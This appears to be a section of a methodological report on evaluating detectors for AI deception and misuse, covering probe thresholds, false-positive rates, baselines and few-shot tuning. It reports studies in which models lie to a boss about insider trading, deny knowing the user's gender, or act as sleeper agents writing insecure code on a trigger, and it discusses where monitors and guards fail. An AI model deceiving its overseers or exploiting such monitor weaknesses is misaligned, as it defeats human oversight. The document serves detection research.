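*AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe for falsification by AI agents, using activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it reprocesses recordings of Gemini. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the bad recordings at an FPR of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. The TPR counts whole recordings while the FPR counts single turns, so the share of harmless recordings with a false alarm could be much higher than 2%.

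### A threshold set on ordinary chat

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, fixed a threshold in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). For the probe that later researchers have examined most closely, one of several in the paper, they paired each true statement of fact with both an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, where a true ending would contradict the instruction to be dishonest.

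*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that the probes were trained on instructed deception but tested on uninstructed deception. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives the model a chance to lie.

The Apollo researchers set the threshold for an FPR of 1% on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute give the published result as a TPR of at least 96%. When they rebuilt the probe, they could match that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The detector scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled from all the calibration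 replies. When they set the threshold using whole-reply scores instead, the TPR on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The correction lowered the TPR, so the original threshold must have been too low and its FPR on Alpaca above 1%. Differences in reply length could cause such an error. If 970 of 1,000 benign replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, while the other 30 have five tokens each and high scores, the short replies supply less than 0.1% of all tokens and barely affect the pooled percentile. Yet all 30 may score above it, which is an FPR of 3% per reply. Cooney and colleagues don't say whether this happened, but they note that the Apollo researchers had found the threshold unstable, with small changes such as the choice of layer greatly altering the TPR.

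Even a correct threshold would give a 1% false-positive rate only on chat like Alpaca's, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds often fail to carry over from one benign dataset to another. The test cases here contain lies, which the calibration data does not, but they also contain bosses, secrets and pressure, which most everyday instructions lack. A probe that responded only to the setting could flag 1% of Alpaca replies, 90% of the lies told to the boss and 60% of the honest answers to the same question. A report could truthfully give this result as "a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%", but an operator whose agents handled confidential trades would face a false-positive rate of 60%.

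The missing figure is the FPR on honest replies in the same scenario. It is probably higher than the FPR on chat, because Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes of this type raise false alarms on replies that are not deceptive, even in simple situations. They also found that the choice of instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, so a report should print the instructions in full, as it would the shots.

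### When nobody can confirm the label

Measuring a false-positive rate on honest replies requires knowing which replies are honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a model is doing this depends on its beliefs and aims, which can't be determined from its words alone.

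One of their three reasons for doubt is that a deceptive act may be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without trying to, while a poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent. A sleeper agent that writes bad code whenever it sees "2024" may be more like the insect.

The model may also be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty test, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the insider-trading test.

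Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. After Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, so its claim "I am Qwen" may have been sincere.

These doubts affect both error rates. In a hypothetical test, the detector flags 1 of 100 honest replies, 54 of 60 strategic lies and 10 of 40 lies told in character.

| Lies told in character | TPR | FPR |
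|---|---|---|
| count as deceptive | 64% | 1% |
| count as benign | 90% | 7.9% |
| are left out | 90% | 1% |

Every row uses the same detector and threshold. A reader who knew the three counts could choose the row that suited their purpose. In practice, researchers can't tell the 40 from the 60, so neither rate has a definite value.

Smith and colleagues examine several workarounds and find none sufficient. Researchers could label a reply as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning admits to it, but any deception the reasoning didn't mention would then count as honest, and a detector that merely spotted the admission would look excellent. They could instead try to detect statements the model believes are false, which are easier to produce than deception, but this still requires knowing what the model believes. They could fine-tune a false belief into a model, but it would remain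 unclear whether the model had adopted it. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether existing probes work on strategic deception, not that the probes will fail.

How much this matters depends on what a detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish the weak hope that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many from the strong hope that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs. A label based on behaviour may be enough for the weak hope. The sleeper-agent test had such a label, because anyone can check whether the code is insecure. The test's AUROC is a sound measure of how well the probe predicts insecure code, but it is uncertain whether predicting insecure code amounts to detecting deception.

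### Lies unlike those in the training data

Probes often transfer well between subjects. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on honest and false answers about 12 geography facts perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history. But all the answers followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a harder test, containing lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several probes on four of its sets in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. The probes' training data included 1,000 examples from another collection, DolusChat. The table gives results for their basic linear probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a fifth of the way through the model's layers. The last column is this report's own calculation.

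| Kind of lie | AUROC | TPR | Lowest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model claims to be something it is not, as instructed | 0.76 | 91% | 16% |
| Model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 8% | 0% |
| Model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 96% | 33% |
| Model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 1% | 0% |

Moustafa and colleagues leave false-positive limits to future work, but their figures imply a minimum FPR. An ROC curve never falls as the FPR rises, so the area under it is at least TPR × (1 − FPR). With an AUROC of 0.64 and a TPR of 96%, the FPR must be at least 1 − 0.64/0.96, or 33%, so reporting only the TPR would make the detector look better than it is.

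An AUROC of 0.14 is worse than guessing, since the probe gave the honest reply the higher score in 86% of pairs. The original benchmark reported a similar AUROC, 0.12, for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Reversing the probe's direction would correct most of the rankings on this set but make most of those on the first set wrong. It would also use information that no operator has in advance, which is why MacDiarmid and colleagues declined to reverse the weak probes in their own comparison.

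The activations seem to contain usable information. New probes trained on half of each set, using activations from a follow-up question about deception, reached AUROCs between 0.75 and 1.00 on the other half, though the probes may have partly learned quirks of each set.

Some labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the labels in the multiple-choice set of hazardous questions, and its judgments differed from 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. If every one of those labels were wrong, a perfect detector would have a TPR of 66% and an FPR of 13%.

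Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what probes respond to when they fail. They had models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or in the role of, say, a flat-earther. They counted any answer that contradicted the normal assistant's belief as a lie, whatever the role, and said so plainly. In their first test, every false answer came with a role in the prompt and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, they placed both answers after the same role prompt. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

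| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Apollo, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |

The second row fits how Apollo trained that probe, since the two classes differed only in the instruction. Another test suggests that the Apollo probe partly tracks obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets, then supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The probe rated the correct answer as more deceptive in 83% of pairs. The Anthropic probe did badly on both role tests, but this is not a failed replication, because its makers designed it to predict misbehaviour by sleeper agents.

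The researchers' own probe scored 0.980 and 0.976 on the two role tests. They had trained it on extra examples in which obeying meant answering falsely, which suggests that better-chosen training data can remove some of these errors. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reaches a similar conclusion about writing style. Probes trained on several styles had average AUROCs of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data.

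However, a new motive for deception is a bigger change than a new style. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes that were nearly perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on missed lies told to please the user. Natarajan and colleagues found that a single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so the second figure is an upper limit. The difference still supports their advice to decide which type of deception matters and build a probe for it. A report should name that type and make no claims about the others.

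### Test models with checked beliefs

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave as a stand-in for natural cases. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models. Some of these treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked.

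To check whether these models held the trained belief, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar shows the speaker's gender. One Qwen version acted on the belief in 60% of cases and the other in 78%. The tasks didn't strictly require using the belief, so even a firm belief would not give 100%.

Cooney and colleagues compared a rebuilt Apollo probe with a probe applied after asking the model "did you lie?" and a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. All three used thresholds set for a 1% flag rate on Alpaca. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of honest replies left unflagged. Doubling it and subtracting one gives the TPR minus the FPR.

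| Detector | Balanced accuracy, models told to lie | Balanced accuracy, models trained to lie | TPR minus FPR, trained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 4 points | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 30 points | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 points | 0.62 |

The two probes rank the trained models' replies equally well, but the Apollo probe's decisions are close to useless because its threshold, set on everyday chat, is wrong for these conversations. An operator would need to know whether the probe flags almost everything or almost nothing. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this, but the paper also plots the TPR, which helps.

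To find out whether fine-tuning had caused the drop, the researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the same secret about gender. The Apollo probe again had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it fails to detect this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by looking for signs of them in the same kind of reasoning. Any test of this kind has a similar problem, because researchers must establish what the model believes before they can label a reply as a lie, and that is itself a form of lie detection. The TPR therefore covers only lies that another method could already expose.

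## Comparisons with simple baselines

A baseline is a simpler or established method that gets the same data as a new detector and runs at the same false-positive rate. Weak baselines can make almost any new method look like an advance. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, for example, the best lie detector was a language model that read the reasoning of the model being tested. If they had tested only the other three detectors, the "did you lie?" probe would have looked like the strongest method available.

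### Sparse autoencoders and better probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for interpreting language models, also make better probes. An SAE is a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any given text. Many latents seem to correspond to a recognisable idea, such as mentions of living rooms. In principle, this should help a few-shot detector, because if one latent already tracks the unwanted behaviour, a handful of examples might be enough to find it.

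The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether ChatGPT wrote a passage. Their main results use activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. To build each SAE probe, they selected up to 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on Gemma's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

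Two of the test conditions resemble few-shot detection. In the first, the number of training examples ranged from 2 to 1,024. In the second, positive cases made up between 5% and 95% of the data.

To measure what SAEs add, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who already has the five standard methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method with the highest validation AUROC and measures it on test data. They repeated this with SAE probes among the choices and checked whether the test AUROC rose. This is fairer than trying many SAE probes on the test data and reporting the best, because one of many probes would probably do well by luck.

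With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered average performance. This can happen because a method sometimes scores best on validation data by chance. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but average performance did not improve meaningfully at any training size or class ratio.

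Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, but they used only one dataset, which might have been unusually favourable. They also took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the whole-prompt method on 60 of their tasks, SAEs looked much better until the researchers improved the baseline too.

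| SAE probe | Baseline | Tasks won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| whole prompt | last token | 19.6% |
| better of the two | better of last token and whole prompt | 8.7% |

The whole-prompt baseline in the last row was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Comparing against it removed more than half of the SAE probes' apparent wins. Bricken and colleagues had also given their baseline the whole prompt, but they took the highest value of each raw activation, which Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. A paper can therefore include a baseline and still draw the wrong conclusion if its authors put much less effort into the baseline than into their own method.

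Despite these results, SAEs might still help some detectors. All the comparisons use AUROC, so an SAE probe might do better at an FPR of 1%, and many of the tasks have nothing to do with safety. But anyone who proposes an SAE-based few-shot detector now needs to show that it beats a well-tuned probe.

### Specialised guards and a one-line prompt

Another simple baseline is to ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. In January and February 2025, researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared this method with five guards on the market. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that the general models consistently did better than the guards, none of which was good enough for high-stakes use. The benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions.

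The general models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, received a single instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign. Two of the guards, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded harmful requests in some of the most dangerous categories. Both specialise in jailbreaks and similar attacks, so the comparison partly tested them on a task they were not built for. The researchers argue that a deployed misuse filter has to handle both plainly worded requests and attacks.

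Many of the guards also flagged any question in a familiar jailbreak template, even a harmless request for a hot chocolate recipe. They had apparently learned to recognise the template rather than harmful requests.

The benchmark's overall score does not count this error. As *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* explains, half of the score comes from the FPR on benign prompts and a quarter each from detecting harmful requests in plain and jailbreak form. The benign prompts are all plainly worded because the researchers considered harmless requests in jailbreak form ambiguous and left them out. A guard therefore loses no points for flagging the hot chocolate recipe.

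A weighted average also lets a higher TPR offset a higher FPR at a fixed rate. Suppose the score is the equally weighted average of the TPR and one minus the FPR. A detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% then scores 89.5%, as does one with a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 5%. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the first has a precision of 0.8% and the second 0.17%, so an operator would be unlikely to consider them equally good.

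The researchers also tried a majority vote among three general models. It raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, with an FPR second only to GPT-4o's. The preliminary test used only 100 prompts, harmful and benign together. If half were harmful, the improvement amounts to two prompts.

Findings on specialised guards changed within about a year. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. On plainly worded harmful content, the best specialised guards matched the best general models, with detection rates of 93% to 96% and similarly low FPRs, and the typical guard was about five times as fast. On jailbreaks, general models still had a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median FPR, though closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions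 in material that the model reads, the top two systems were dedicated detectors.

The new benchmark also includes 100 harmless requests put through the same jailbreak techniques as the harmful ones, so it can reveal whether a guard reacts only to the technique. Its 300 plainly worded benign prompts are easier because none are borderline, so the false-positive rate on them is probably lower than on live traffic.

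Guards and general models both improve quickly, so comparisons between them go out of date. A new guard that outperforms a prompted general model from early 2025 may still do worse than a prompted model available today. A report should therefore give the general model's version, the exact prompt and the date of the test.

### Why detection rates need a matched FPR

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of detectors that can't be ranked from their published rates. It adapts three jailbreak guards to work on encrypted prompts, which the server can process without being able to read them: GradSafe (described earlier), Llama Guard 3, and JBShield, which looks for signs of toxic content and jailbreaks in a model's activations. The encrypted guards made the same decisions as the ordinary ones in 99.7% of cases, so encryption had little effect on the results.

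| Guard | Benign prompts rejected | FPR | Attacks flagged, average of six families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 33 of 1,805 | 1.83% | 61.3% |
| GradSafe | 3 of 1,805 | 0.17% | 37.7% |
| JBShield | 1 of 1,805 | 0.06% | 23.0% |

JBShield has the lowest FPR and Llama Guard the highest detection rate. Min and colleagues attribute the low FPRs of GradSafe and JBShield to "more permissive detection rules" and don't claim that these are better guards. Each guard ran at its own fixed threshold. Detection rate and FPR fall together down the table, as they would if someone raised a single detector's threshold.

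The table provides little evidence about how the three guards rank, as a rough calculation shows. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, all three guards would have nearly the same ROC curve. At Llama Guard's FPR of 1.83%, GradSafe would flag about 70% of attacks and JBShield about 67%, both more than Llama Guard's 61%. But real scores may be distributed quite differently, and JBShield's single false alarm is weak evidence about its FPR. It is also compatible with a true FPR of 0.3%, which would reduce the estimate for JBShield from 67% to 46%.

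To compare the guards properly, the researchers would need to set each guard's threshold to give the same FPR, say 1%, on the same benign prompts, and then measure detection. Matching FPRs is unnecessary only when one detector has both a lower FPR and a higher detection rate. GradSafe flagged 96% of AutoDAN attacks and Llama Guard 79%, so GradSafe did better on those attacks despite its lower FPR. On GCG attacks, Llama Guard flagged 97% and GradSafe 23%, and Llama Guard's higher FPR could account for part of that gap.

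Min and colleagues also tested the model with no guard, a baseline that many papers omit. Without a guard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to about 297 of the 2,215 attacks. Llama Guard prevented about 70 of these answers, GradSafe three and JBShield none. JBShield flagged 23% of attacks on average, but the model resisted all of the flagged attacks without a guard. A report that claims a detector makes a system safer therefore needs to give the attack success rate alongside the detection rate.

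### Matching the number of labels

The amount of training data can distort a comparison as much as the threshold can. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) present JDPI, a detector meant to need fewer labels. They fine-tune a small text-embedding model so that harmful examples lie close together and far from benign ones. They group each class's examples into clusters and use the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new prompt's score depends on whether it lies nearer to a harmful or a benign prototype.

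JDPI is not few-shot, although prototypes are standard in few-shot classification. As a baseline, Qiu and Li trained a linear classifier on the same embeddings, using an additional set of labelled examples.

| Dataset | Labels, JDPI | Labels, classifier | Accuracy, JDPI | Accuracy, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 15,846 | 51,846 | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 11,994 | 47,994 | 95.2% | 95.5% |
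| BeaverTailsQA | 15,846 | 51,846 | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| TomGibbs | 1,488 | 4,368 | 89.7% | 95.3% |

On the first two datasets, JDPI gets nearly the same accuracy with about 70% fewer labels. But Qiu and Li didn't train the classifier on as few labels as JDPI used, so the reduction may have nothing to do with prototypes. If the classifier also reached 94% on WildGuardMix with 15,846 labels, the other 36,000 were unnecessary. The embedding model had already trained on some of those examples, which might make a classifier trained on them overconfident. Running the comparison would show whether this matters.

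Qiu and Li also compare JDPI with Llama Guard 3, and JDPI's AUROC is higher by 0.17 to 0.31. They state clearly that they adapted JDPI to each dataset but did not adapt Llama Guard. They also tested JDPI on datasets it had not been adapted to. In the ten of these tests that shared no prompts with its training data, JDPI's average AUROC was 0.73, and Llama Guard's, weighted to match the same test sets, was 0.69. JDPI's average would have been 0.95 with adaptation, so most of its advantage over Llama Guard came from labelled examples of the test dataset, which could have improved Llama Guard as well.

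An unsuitable threshold can also make a baseline perform much worse. In a test on multi-turn conversations, JDPI had an accuracy of 89.3% and the classifier 63.4%. The classifier had flagged every conversation, so its accuracy was the share of conversations that were harmful. Qiu and Li had chosen its threshold on complete prompts and then applied it after every turn. When the classifier used an embedding model saved one round of training earlier, it flagged only 30.5% of benign conversations and beat JDPI by four points. A baseline with an FPR of 100% needs a new threshold before it is compared with other detectors.

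### Cost and wide error bars

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared probes with prompted language models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probes, developed for Gemini models, flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Like JDPI, they are not few-shot, but the comparison is unusually thorough. The researchers trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data, so the simple linear probe had as many training runs as the new designs. They also tried eight other prompts for the language models, without significant improvement.

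To rank the classifiers, the researchers combined all the error rates into one weighted score. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks. False positives on harmless security questions count for much less, because the researchers consider an occasional one acceptable. The table shows the combined score and some of the separate error rates.

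| Classifier | FPR, ordinary short prompts | FPR, harmless security questions | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Selected new probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
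| Linear probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The linear probe looks tolerable on short attacks but misses nearly all attacks hidden in very long prompts, because it averages its score over every token. Against this baseline alone, the new probe would seem a triumph. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is somewhat worse on the weighted error but more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. (The paper's text credits a related probe with outperforming all the language models, but its results table puts both Flash and Pro ahead.)

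The prompted models return a verdict without a score, so the researchers couldn't adjust the models' thresholds. Pro raises fewer false alarms than Flash but misses more attacks, which may only mean that it has a higher threshold for flagging. The comparison between the new probe and Flash Lite is more direct because both flag 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, and the probe has lower error rates in the other three columns. A developer can often get a score from a prompted model by comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers, as Min and colleagues did with Llama Guard.

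A cheap detector can also screen prompts for an expensive one, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone. They also report that such a combination can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide, and the intervals overlap for most of the settings they tried. A few-shot detector that performs worse than a large model might therefore still be a good first stage, and a report could test it in that role.

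Because the error bars were wide, the researchers also could not recommend a single kind of probe. They resampled their training runs to estimate how often one design would beat another if each got 100 attempts. The selected probe beat the linear ones every time, but it beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, an automated program-search system, only 51% of the time. Developers can use this result to rule out the plain linear probe for long prompts, though it doesn't show which replacement is best. A table with only the lowest error in bold would have suggested more certainty than the data support.

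### A minimum set of baselines

Four baselines are easy enough to run for almost any few-shot detector. All four should use the same calibration data, test cases and FPR as the detector. Those that learn from examples should also get the same shots, benign contrast examples and generated variants, because removing the variants changed the ranking of defences in tests by Peng and colleagues.

The first baseline is the guard before it has learned from the shots. A detection rate of 80% after adaptation is much less impressive if the original guard already detected 75%. The two rates must be measured at the same FPR, because adaptation may simply raise every score.

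The second baseline is a general language model with a short prompt describing the behaviour. It tests whether the detector needs special training, since a general model may already recognise the behaviour from a description. Developers should run this baseline with and without the few-shot examples, and report the cost and delay per request.

The third is logistic regression on text embeddings or, if the developer has access to them, the model's activations. It trains in minutes, and comparing against it shows whether a more elaborate method makes better use of the same examples. For long prompts, it should use more than the last token, as the SAE results show. Tehabsim and colleagues' retest included such a probe, which beat all the more elaborate detectors on Llama-3 at the strictest FPR.

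The last baseline is a trivial feature of the text, such as its length or perplexity, and it mainly tests whether the dataset contains shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE latent which responds mostly to punctuation separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82. In that dataset, the ChatGPT passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a detector could score well by learning only this difference. Jailbreaks are often longer than ordinary prompts, so length could provide a similar shortcut. A trivial feature can also be a strong baseline, as perplexity was on one attack family in the retest.

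The invented figures below show how such a comparison might look for a detector built from ten shots. Every method has an FPR of 1% on the same benign traffic.

| Method | Shots used | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| New detector | 10 | 80% |
| Original guard | 0 | 74% |
| Prompted general model | 0 | 78% |
| Prompted general model | 10 | 86% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 10 | 79% |
| Prompt length | 0 | 52% |

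The new detector's 80% is only six points above the original guard and one above logistic regression, and the prompted model does better with the same ten examples. The developers could still justify their detector if it costs far less to run than the prompted model. They would first need to test it on benign prompts as long as the attacks, because flagging prompts by length alone would catch half of the attacks in this test.

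## Sample sizes, choice of examples and errors in the labels

A detector said to learn from ten examples may get much of its performance from hundreds of others that its developers used to choose its settings. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) measured how much these uncounted examples had inflated earlier results. Researchers had reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, but many had chosen the prompt's wording by its accuracy on a large held-out set. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning, as opposed to true few-shot learning, in which developers make every choice using only the few examples.

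"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" (Perez et al., 2021) tested how well a prompt can be chosen without further data. Nine language models were given five examples each of factual questions, such as where Dante was born, with about a dozen candidate prompts per type of question. Cross-validation hid each example in turn, tested how well the model predicted it from the other four, and kept the prompt with the best average. These prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than prompts chosen with held-out data. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time, and using 40 examples instead of five didn't clearly help.

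The models could still learn from a few examples, but some of their reported ability came from tuning. The same was true of ADAPET, then a leading method for training on 32 examples. It averaged 77.2 on eight language tasks with the settings that scored best on validation data, 73.9 with random settings and 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation. The lower scores put it behind two older methods it had seemed to beat.

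Detectors have similar settings, and changing them can greatly affect the results. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to flag malicious prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, taking the activations from a different token raised the detection rate on one set of attacks from 43% to 65% and lowered it on another from 71% to 29%. Fomin also tried four wordings of a prompt that asks a language model to spot injected instructions. The detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and the FPR from 1.4% to 18.9%. A developer who used 200 extra labelled attacks to choose the token or the wording would have built the detector from 200 examples not counted in their paper's title.

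Tehabsim and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their linear probe's layer through cross-validation on the 1,600 reference prompts, without using the test attacks. Cross-validation is too unreliable to choose a layer with only five shots, so a developer might do better to choose it using older attack families and report this. Benign prompts used to set the threshold don't count as shots, but attacks used to adjust it do.

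Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers count every example that influenced any decision, list all the settings they tried, and state how many times they ran the final test, ideally once. They also argue that researchers should compare a tuned few-shot method with methods trained on all the examples it used. For a detector with ten shots and 200 tuning attacks, the baseline should therefore be trained on all 210.

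### Repeating the test with different shots

Even with honest counting, a result from one set of shots may depend heavily on chance. In Tehabsim and colleagues' retest, the share of one attack family that a detector caught ranged from none to all across 50 random seeds, each used to select a set of reference examples.

Earlier work in image recognition found the same problem. *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (2021) searched for the best and worst training images for six few-shot methods. Even with ten images per class, the worst choices in most cases made the classifier less accurate than random guessing. A deliberate search finds sets that chance would rarely produce, but *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* (2022) reports that accuracy in the worst of 500 random trials was also far below average. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based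 Vulnerability Detection* (2025) studied a security task closer to this one, finding vulnerabilities in code. It compared several ways of choosing examples for a language model's prompt, and random choice gave the most variable results.

An average over draws can hide this variation. Suppose a developer builds a detector from ten different sets of five shots, sets each threshold for an FPR of 1%, and measures these TPRs on the same test attacks:

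84%, 81%, 79%, 86%, 77%, 82%, 80%, 41%, 85%, 75%

The mean over the ten draws is 77%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of draws, is 4 points. If a paper reported "77% ± 4", the 4 would describe the uncertainty in the mean. But an operator gets a single draw, and one of these ten caught fewer than half of the attacks. The standard deviation and the worst draw are more useful to that operator, and with so few draws the paper could report all ten results.

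The result from the worst draw of examples means little without the number of draws, because it tends to get worse as more draws are made. Five draws have a 23% chance of including one from the worst 5% of all possible draws, and 59 draws have a 95% chance. A low percentile of the results, such as the tenth, is easier to compare between papers that use different numbers of draws.

The draws should also resemble the way examples reach a developer. The first three sightings of a new jailbreak may all come from one forum post, so picking three examples at random from a varied collection would make the task look easier than it is. A developer with only ten real examples can't make many independent draws, because the 252 ways to split them into five for building the detector and five for testing overlap heavily. Each test would also include only five real examples.

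### What a small count can support

The number of test cases limits the result too, and the simplest case is a detector that raises no false alarms. If the true FPR is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of no false alarms in *n* benign prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and warns that finding no events does not prove a treatment safe. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a detector flags none of 3,000 benign prompts, and 60 of them are medical questions, the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 0.1% overall but 5% for medical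 questions.

| Benign prompts, none flagged | 95% upper bound on FPR | False alarms per million benign prompts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A claim that the FPR is below 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. With one false alarm, the number rises to about 4,700, and with two, to 6,300. Developers should plan for a few false alarms, because even a detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, would produce none on 3,000 prompts only 22% of the time.

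*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an FPR of 0.00% for AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Each of its four tests had about 1,000 benign prompts, which puts the upper bound on the FPR at 0.3%. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, an FPR of 0.3% means a precision of about 3%, while an FPR of zero means 100%. A sample of 1,000 is too small to distinguish between these two rates. The four tests may also have used the same benign prompts, so they can't simply be pooled into a sample of 4,000.

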